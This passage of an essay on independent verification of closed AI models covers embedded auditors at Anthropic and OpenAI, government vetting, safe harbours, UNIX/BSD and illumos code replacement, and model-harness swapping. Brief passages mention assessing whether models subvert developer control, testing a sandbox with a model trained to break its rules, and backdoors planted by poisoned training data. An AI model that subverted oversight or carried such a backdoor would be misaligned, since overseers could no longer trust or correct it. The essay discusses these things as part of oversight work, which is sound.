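METR relies on donations, though AI companies give it access to models and free tokens. It has a published conflict-of-interest policy. In that first review, METR (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low. METR asked Anthropic for more evidence and received some in writing and some in conversation. It also read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so it could tell readers about the redactions.

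METR (2026), however, did not think another Anthropic report adequately supported its conclusion about the automation of AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

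In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions.

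In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly how much was missing, which is better than undisclosed redactions, but they couldn't redo the analysis.

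METR also restricts information internally, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A UNIX licensee, by contrast, could show the source code to a class of students.

Some critics think employee-like access could compromise auditors' independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that auditors will befriend the staff. But he also says that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. Fixed terms and rotating teams might help, since auditors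 could talk to staff without staying long enough to become colleagues.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would assess four claims, including that training hadn't encouraged models to subvert their developer's control and that models hadn't attempted this during internal use.

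OpenAI agreed to show the evaluators selected models, saved versions from training, relevant training data and monitoring records, and to let them talk to researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules for publication. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

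This last rule is stricter than it may seem, because Chiodo thinks auditors learn a lot from people. But it also helps readers, because someone can later hold a formal attestation against the company.

### Government testing and hired auditors

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that in a few cases the institutes have also seen internal documentation and the models' reasoning. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so they don't need the developers' money, but participation is voluntary and they depend on the developers for access. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets federal agencies vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developers agree. The testing framework was confidential, so the public couldn't tell what passing would mean. In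 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire private auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the underlying White House accord doesn't define who may audit or what counts as independent. A firm that helped design a company's safety controls could apparently then assess them. The gap is real, although Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from accreditation rules.

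State laws are beginning to fill this gap. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Illinois now requires annual independent audits of developers of the most advanced models and has rules on access, record-keeping and publication. California will develop standards for auditors and bar unregistered auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

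| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | Who chooses and pays | What becomes public | Could a second party repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T source licence | Complete AT&T source | Licensees apply and pay AT&T | Findings, but not the code | Yes, any other licensee |
| METR at Anthropic, late 2026 | Internal tools and non-public evidence | Anthropic chooses; donors fund METR | Main conclusions and a description of the redactions | Only with Anthropic's consent |
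| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI chooses | Two reports, subject to redaction | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| US federal vetting | Advanced systems before release | The government runs and funds it; developers volunteer | Not the testing framework | No, since outsiders don't know the procedure |
| Illinois audits | What the access rules require | The developer presumably hires the auditor | What the publication rules require | Perhaps in part, from retained records |

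### Safe harbours for independent researchers

Researchers without a vendor agreement can choose their own questions and publish everything, but they risk a lawsuit or a closed account. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts, and an independent body such as a university could help decide who qualifies.

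Brundage and colleagues recommend that lawmakers and developers adopt "targeted" safe harbours, which would protect only people who follow established good practice. Their scope is hard to set. A broad exemption could shield someone who merely claims to be a researcher, or leave nobody liable for harm that a careless test causes. If the company alone decides who is acting in good faith, it can exclude its critics.

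A safe harbour protects the kind of testing that others can most easily repeat, and the vendor doesn't choose the tester. It doesn't give anyone access to the weights or training records, but it could provide a useful check on commissioned audits. If outsiders regularly found failures that a favourable audit had missed, the auditor would need to explain why.

### Trusting the auditor in place of the vendor

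Many people will object that an audit just replaces the vendor's word with the auditor's, and this is largely true for those who see only the published report. METR may have verified some of Anthropic's claims, but its readers are relying on METR's word for that. The auditor also gets most of its evidence from the vendor.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) replies that the company can't publish everything, because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong, since detailed results from tests of a model's weapons knowledge, for example, could themselves be dangerous. The second is weaker, since it protects the company's lead, and it seems to be the one that mattered in November. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".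 It could argue that faster competitors would make AI more dangerous for everyone, but a company with purely commercial motives would redact the same passages.

Even so, replacing one party's word with another's can be worthwhile if the second party has different interests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that a higher figure was plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of the public version alone could not have noticed the difference.

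This works only if auditors are independent enough to report findings that the companies they audit won't like. Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs in the industry. They also want a public body that can discipline bad auditors, and standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for a lenient one. METR relies on donations, which removes some of the financial pressure, but a company could still refuse to invite it back.

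A second auditor would help more, especially if someone other than the developer chose it. UNIX had this protection almost by accident, because hundreds of licensees held the same source and each could read it for themselves. An AI company could give two teams access to the same records and let both publish their verdicts. The teams would need to request evidence independently, because if they see only the same selected documents, they can easily make the same mistake. For automated tests, secure hardware can let others check a score without seeing the weights.

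Most readers of audit reports will have to rely on a single auditor for now. They can at least look for a statement of what the company removed and whether the removals affected the conclusions. Without one, they can't tell a complete account from a heavily edited one.

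## Replacing the closed part

An outsider who can't inspect a closed part, or send an auditor to inspect it, may be able to replace it. If someone writes an independent version and the rest of the system runs on it, users no longer have to trust the vendor's version. They also learn how much the closed part contributed, because whoever replaces it has to supply everything it did. Programmers at Berkeley did this with UNIX around 1990, and others did most of it with OpenSolaris twenty years later.

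### Networking Release 2 and 386BSD

After Berkeley released its networking code in 1989, Keith Bostic of the university's UNIX group suggested releasing much more of the system without AT&T's code. McKusick recalls that he and their colleague Mike Karels agreed to tackle the kernel if Bostic could get the hundreds of utilities and the large C library rewritten, but that they privately expected this condition to end the discussion.

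Bostic asked volunteers to rewrite the utilities from scratch, using only their published descriptions. The volunteers' only reward was a credit next to the name of the utility they rewrote. At first they mostly sent in trivial programs, but within 18 months they had rewritten nearly all the important utilities and libraries.

The three men then spent several months removing code from the distribution, file by file, that came from 32V, the AT&T version on which Berkeley had built its system. They could recognize this code because Berkeley had a licence to read AT&T's source. They also repeatedly asked AT&T's UNIX subsidiary to review the software before release. According to the judge in the later lawsuit, *Unix System Laboratories, Inc. v. Berkeley Software Design, Inc.* (Debevoise 1993), it allegedly refused, although it had done such reviews for others. They couldn't easily rewrite six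 remaining kernel files, so in June 1991 they published everything else as Networking Release 2, or Net/2.

Bill Jolitz, who had adapted Berkeley's system to ordinary PCs, wrote replacements for the missing pieces. According to *Porting Unix to the 386*, his series of magazine articles, these included `execve`, the system call that starts a program, and the buffer cache, which keeps recently used disk blocks in memory. McKusick writes that Jolitz had replaced all six files within six months of the release. Jolitz's own dates are a little later. *386BSD 0.0 announcement* says that he fell out with the Berkeley group and started again from a clean copy of Net/2 in late November 1991, and his release notes are from March 1992.

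Everything that had to be added to make Net/2 run fitted on one 360-kilobyte floppy disk, while the whole system's source took up about 31 megabytes. Jolitz and Jolitz (1992), in *Porting Unix to the 386 Missing Pieces II*, could therefore print the missing source code in two magazine instalments.

The replacement was rough. Jolitz's `execve` couldn't run shell scripts, the system sometimes froze while waiting for a lost signal from the hardware, and the first release lacked common tools such as `grep` and `sort`. But anyone could now read and fix all of it. Within a few months users had sent in more fixes than Jolitz could handle, and some of them formed the NetBSD group to maintain the system.

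### The BSD lawsuit

Berkeley Software Design (BSDI), which Debevoise says McKusick, Karels and Bostic had founded, added Jolitz's files to Net/2 and advertised the result for $995. BSDI called this a 99% discount on AT&T's price for source and binaries, and claimed in its literature that the product "contains no AT&T licensed code". AT&T's subsidiary, Unix System Laboratories (USL), sued BSDI in April 1992 and later sued the university.

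USL hired a professor, John Carson, who spent more than 400 hours comparing Net/2 with 32V. Excluding comments and header files (which hold definitions that programs share), the overlap was 56 lines out of roughly 231,000 in the kernel and 130 out of 1.3 million elsewhere. Carson also found 80 files with names, comments or instructions identical or very similar to AT&T's.

Berkeley and BSDI argued that virtually all of this overlap was already public, consisted of comments, or was necessary for compatibility. A program written for UNIX refers to certain functions and header files by name, so a replacement has to use the same names. Carson replied that 30% of the internal functions, which outside programs never used, also had the same names in both systems. Debevoise agreed that Berkeley could apparently have changed these names without affecting compatibility.

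Debevoise nevertheless refused to stop BSDI from distributing its system. AT&T had given thousands of licensees the source of 32V without a copyright notice, so USL was unlikely to succeed in defending its copyright under the law of the time. The parties settled in January 1994. By McKusick's count, Berkeley removed three of the 18,000 files in Net/2 (Debevoise put the total at 8,000), made minor changes to others, and added USL's copyright notice to about 70. McKusick isn't a neutral witness, but Carson's comparison also suggests that very little AT&T code was left, and Carson was working for the other side.

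### OpenSolaris's closed binaries

OpenSolaris still depended on the "encumbered binaries" that Sun had supplied without source. On 3 August 2010 Garrett D'Amore, a Solaris engineer, announced illumos, a project to replace them. *Project Announcement* (D'Amore, 2010) identifies the most important of these as a component needed to build the C library. The others included the file-locking service for network disks, parts of the cryptographic software and several drivers. D'Amore wanted any program compiled for Solaris to run on illumos without recompiling, so existing programs could be used to test the new parts.

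Bryan Cantrill, another former Sun engineer, said at the launch that outsiders had always had the right to fork OpenSolaris (develop their own version of it), but not the power, because some of the source code was missing. He added on his blog that Sun had also employed nearly everyone who knew Solaris well enough to do so, until many of them left in early 2010. D'Amore called the project insurance in case Oracle stopped releasing source code, though he didn't expect that to happen. Oracle stopped publishing its kernel updates that year.

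The new system could already boot at the launch, but replacing the remaining parts took much longer. In October 2013 jeffpc (2013) proposed removing the machinery for building the closed source tree, which meant deleting 948 lines. An illumos build guide, with examples from 2019, says that a "small handful" of closed components remain and that work to replace them is ongoing. In *Random thoughts on a Next Generation Tribblix*, ptribble (2025) described `cpp`, which prepares source code for compiling, as the last closed binary in his distribution, Tribblix. He had dropped some closed text-conversion files because they were useless. Even so, Tribblix's *Building illumos-gate* says developers still need the whole set of closed components to build the system.

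One of the harder parts to replace was the software that negotiates keys for encrypted network connections. McDonald, a former Sun engineer, explains that its library stayed closed because it was mostly another vendor's code. In May 2015 researchers published Logjam, a weakness in a common way of agreeing on keys. *Logjam & IKE*, a message on OmniOS-discuss to users of another illumos distribution, goes through the closed program's settings and marks those its author would retire or question if the source were open. Users could avoid the weaker settings, but they couldn't inspect or repair the program.

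### What made these replacements possible

Both projects had public interfaces to work from. Manual pages and header files described what each utility or function had to do, so a volunteer could write a new `sort` without seeing AT&T's version and test it on any input. The new code could be completely different from AT&T's.

The gaps were also small, and programmers knew where to find them. Berkeley could read the AT&T source, and illumos developers had Sun's package of closed files, so both could list what was missing. They could then replace one file at a time and check whether the system still worked.

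Mistakes also wasted little time. By illumos's estimate, a full build takes between twenty minutes and a few hours on one machine, so a programmer whose new driver crashed could fix it and try again the same day.

A closed AI model meets these conditions much less well. The vendor's public interface documentation gives the format of requests and answers, but no document specifies what the model should answer, so nobody could recreate GPT-5.6 Sol from its documentation. A developer could instead train a substitute on the closed model's answers, but the substitute might copy the original's faults, and the vendor's terms may forbid such training.

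The closed weights also contain nearly everything the model can do. Engineers can't replace them one piece at a time, as Jolitz replaced files, because producing new weights takes a training run. Outsiders can substitute a model that somebody else has already trained if the harness is open, or train one themselves if the recipe is open.

### Swapping the model in an open harness

In arrangement A, anyone can edit the open harness to call another company's model or an open-weight model running on their own computer. This is easier than anything Berkeley did because the replacement already exists. The nearest UNIX equivalent is moving a set of GNU tools from Solaris to Linux.

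Scores can change a lot after such a swap. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, compares results for several models in the same harness and for the same model in several harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects larger differences between harnesses, including some from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard. These come from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a subset of the coding benchmark:

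| Kept the same | Changed | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 49.0% to 73.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 52.8% to 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent to PatchPilot | SWE-bench Verified | 33.6% to 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL Generalist to SWE-Agent | Verified Mini | 34% to 68% |
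| GPT-5, medium reasoning | HAL Generalist to SWE-Agent | Verified Mini | 12% to 46% |

The survey finds a much smaller spread between harnesses for newer models, from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, it groups Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, so part of that spread comes from differences between the two models. The results on Verified Mini show that a poor match between model and harness can still halve a strong model's score.

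Some differences of this kind are unreliable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in four harnesses on simulated customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267, but each combination was run only once on 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks. Random variation between runs could account for about two of those.

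Outsiders can separate these influences by testing several models in several harnesses, more than once each. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and chance differences between runs. The interaction measures whether a harness suits some models better than others. Suppose two models get these average scores, with no variation between runs:

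| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Average | 65 | 53 | 59 |

Each model's average is 1 point from the overall average of 59, and each harness's average is 6 points from it. If the two effects just added up, Model A would score 59 + 1 + 6 = 66 in Harness 1. It scores 70, so the interaction is 4 points, and it is the same size in the other three cells. Squaring each effect and summing over the four cells gives 4 for the models, 144 for the harnesses and 64 for the interaction. The harness share combines the last two, so it is 208/212, or 98%.

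In this example, Model A wins in one harness and Model B in the other. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can also reverse the order of models on a single real benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, and its estimates run from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on one about reproducing research. The low estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The paper recommends using several harnesses to evaluate the model itself. A customer who will use only one combination of model and harness can test just that one.

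Replacing the model is most useful for checking claims about the harness. OpenAI says that the Codex harness enforces the user's sandbox and approval rules. An outsider could test this by connecting an open-weight model trained to break those rules. If the sandbox held, the protection would come from the harness and not from the good behaviour of OpenAI's model. The outsider could also check whether retaining earlier reasoning helps other models on ARC-AGI-3, as OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol. An improvement would support OpenAI's explanation, but a lack of improvement wouldn't refute it, because the feature might suit only OpenAI's models.

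Swapping reveals very little about the original model. If a substitute scores 10 points lower, the outsider has measured the difference between two models in one harness, which the vendor may have trained its own model to use. Grok 4, for instance, scored 14 to 16 points higher in its developer's harness than in SWE-agent. The outsider still doesn't know what data the original learned from, whether it has a hidden backdoor, or whether the vendor changed it last week. A customer who swaps successfully no longer needs to know these things about the original, but now needs to know them about the substitute.

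### Retraining from an open recipe

In arrangement B, outsiders have the weights and want to replace the closed training process. They can't rerun OpenAI's training of gpt-oss-120b without its data, but they can train a different model from a published recipe. Ai2's OLMo 3 has one of the most complete recipes.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-weight Think model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. This comes to

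56 × 24 × 1,024 ≈ 1.38 million chip-hours,

or about 157 years on a single chip. At $3 an hour, the cluster would cost about $4.1 million. Some developers assume lower prices. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, budgets €2 an hour for the older A100 chips used in a much smaller run, and at that rate OLMo 3's hours would cost about €2.8 million. Ai2 then continued the last stage of training for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce OLMo 3.1, which adds about 8% to the total.

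Ai2 prefers to report elapsed time because a single dollar figure can mislead. It cites the widely quoted $5.576 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 as an example of a figure converted from chip-hours. Such figures often leave out the later stages of training and the experiments needed to choose settings. The final reinforcement learning for OLMo 3 took about five days, with at least one day lost to technical problems. Someone following the finished recipe could skip many of the experiments, so repeating the training should cost less than developing it did. A government or large company could afford to repeat it, but few other outsiders could, and nobody could rebuild the model every evening as illumos developers rebuild their system.

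The new model would be similar to OLMo 3, but its weights would not be the same unless training used strict arithmetic like OPEN-1B's. Reinforcement learning makes small rounding differences grow because the model learns partly from its own answers. A small change early on leads to different answers, which the model then trains on.

A similar model may be enough for someone who wants a replacement, just as a rewritten `sort` could replace AT&T's even though its code was different. But users could check the output of `sort` against a written description, while users of the retrained model can only test it on a sample of tasks and hope that it behaves similarly on the rest.

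Retraining is weaker as a check on the original model. If several new models trained from the recipe scored about as well as OLMo 3, this would be good evidence that the published data and methods were sufficient to reach its scores, but it wouldn't prove that Ai2 had used nothing else. A few hundred poisoned documents could have planted a backdoor in the original without noticeably changing its scores, and the new models wouldn't have it. The check is even weaker for gpt-oss-120b. A model trained from Ai2's recipe could replace it, but training that model wouldn't show whether OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss-120b's data.

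### Will open models displace closed ones?

Customers wouldn't have to replace closed models one by one if open models took over the market. Zuckerberg predicted that they would in 2024, when he compared Llama to Linux. By September 2026 some evidence supported his forecast, although the leading open models weren't Llama's successors.

Mozilla reported that month that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' index, at 60% of the price. Epoch AI put the average lag at about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, was 4.4 months. At that date the tasks that closed models could handle were doubling in length about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months meant that they could manage tasks

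2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. Mozilla found a faster doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This is probably too optimistic, since Mozilla also notes that the gap resets with every release cycle, and it may be easier to follow a leader than to pass one.

Open models were already widely used. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, and its figures exclude people who use a vendor's service directly. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production less often, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla blames on poor tooling. The top four models on Artificial Analysis' index were closed, and closed models had a large lead in professional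 work and in finding facts in very long documents.

Open models will probably take over much of the routine work, where a lag of four months hardly matters. The comparison with Linux is less convincing for the most demanding work. Programmers at many companies could improve Linux together, because each could add a driver or fix a fault in the same source code. Developers can fine-tune a model's weights, but they can't easily combine hundreds of separately fine-tuned versions into one better model. They mostly wait for the original company to train the next model.

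That company may stop publishing, as Oracle did and as Meta did for a while. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten came from Chinese developers, so a change of policy in one country could remove most of the supply. Users would keep the weights they had. But if the length of the tasks closed models can handle kept doubling every 5.5 months, a model that matched them today would handle tasks less than a quarter as long as theirs in a year. In Cantrill's terms, users would have the right to fork, but they would need several million dollars and a good recipe to have the power to do it.

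Prices can change too. Linux users could always get a copy for free, whereas most people who use a large open-weight model pay someone to run it. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of its output by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Its customers could at least look for another company to run the same weights, which customers of a closed model can't do.

If open weights displaced closed models, outsiders could keep fixed copies, rerun old tests and notice when a hosting company substituted a different model. They still couldn't check most claims about training, because open-weight models seldom come with their training data, whereas Linux came with its complete source code.
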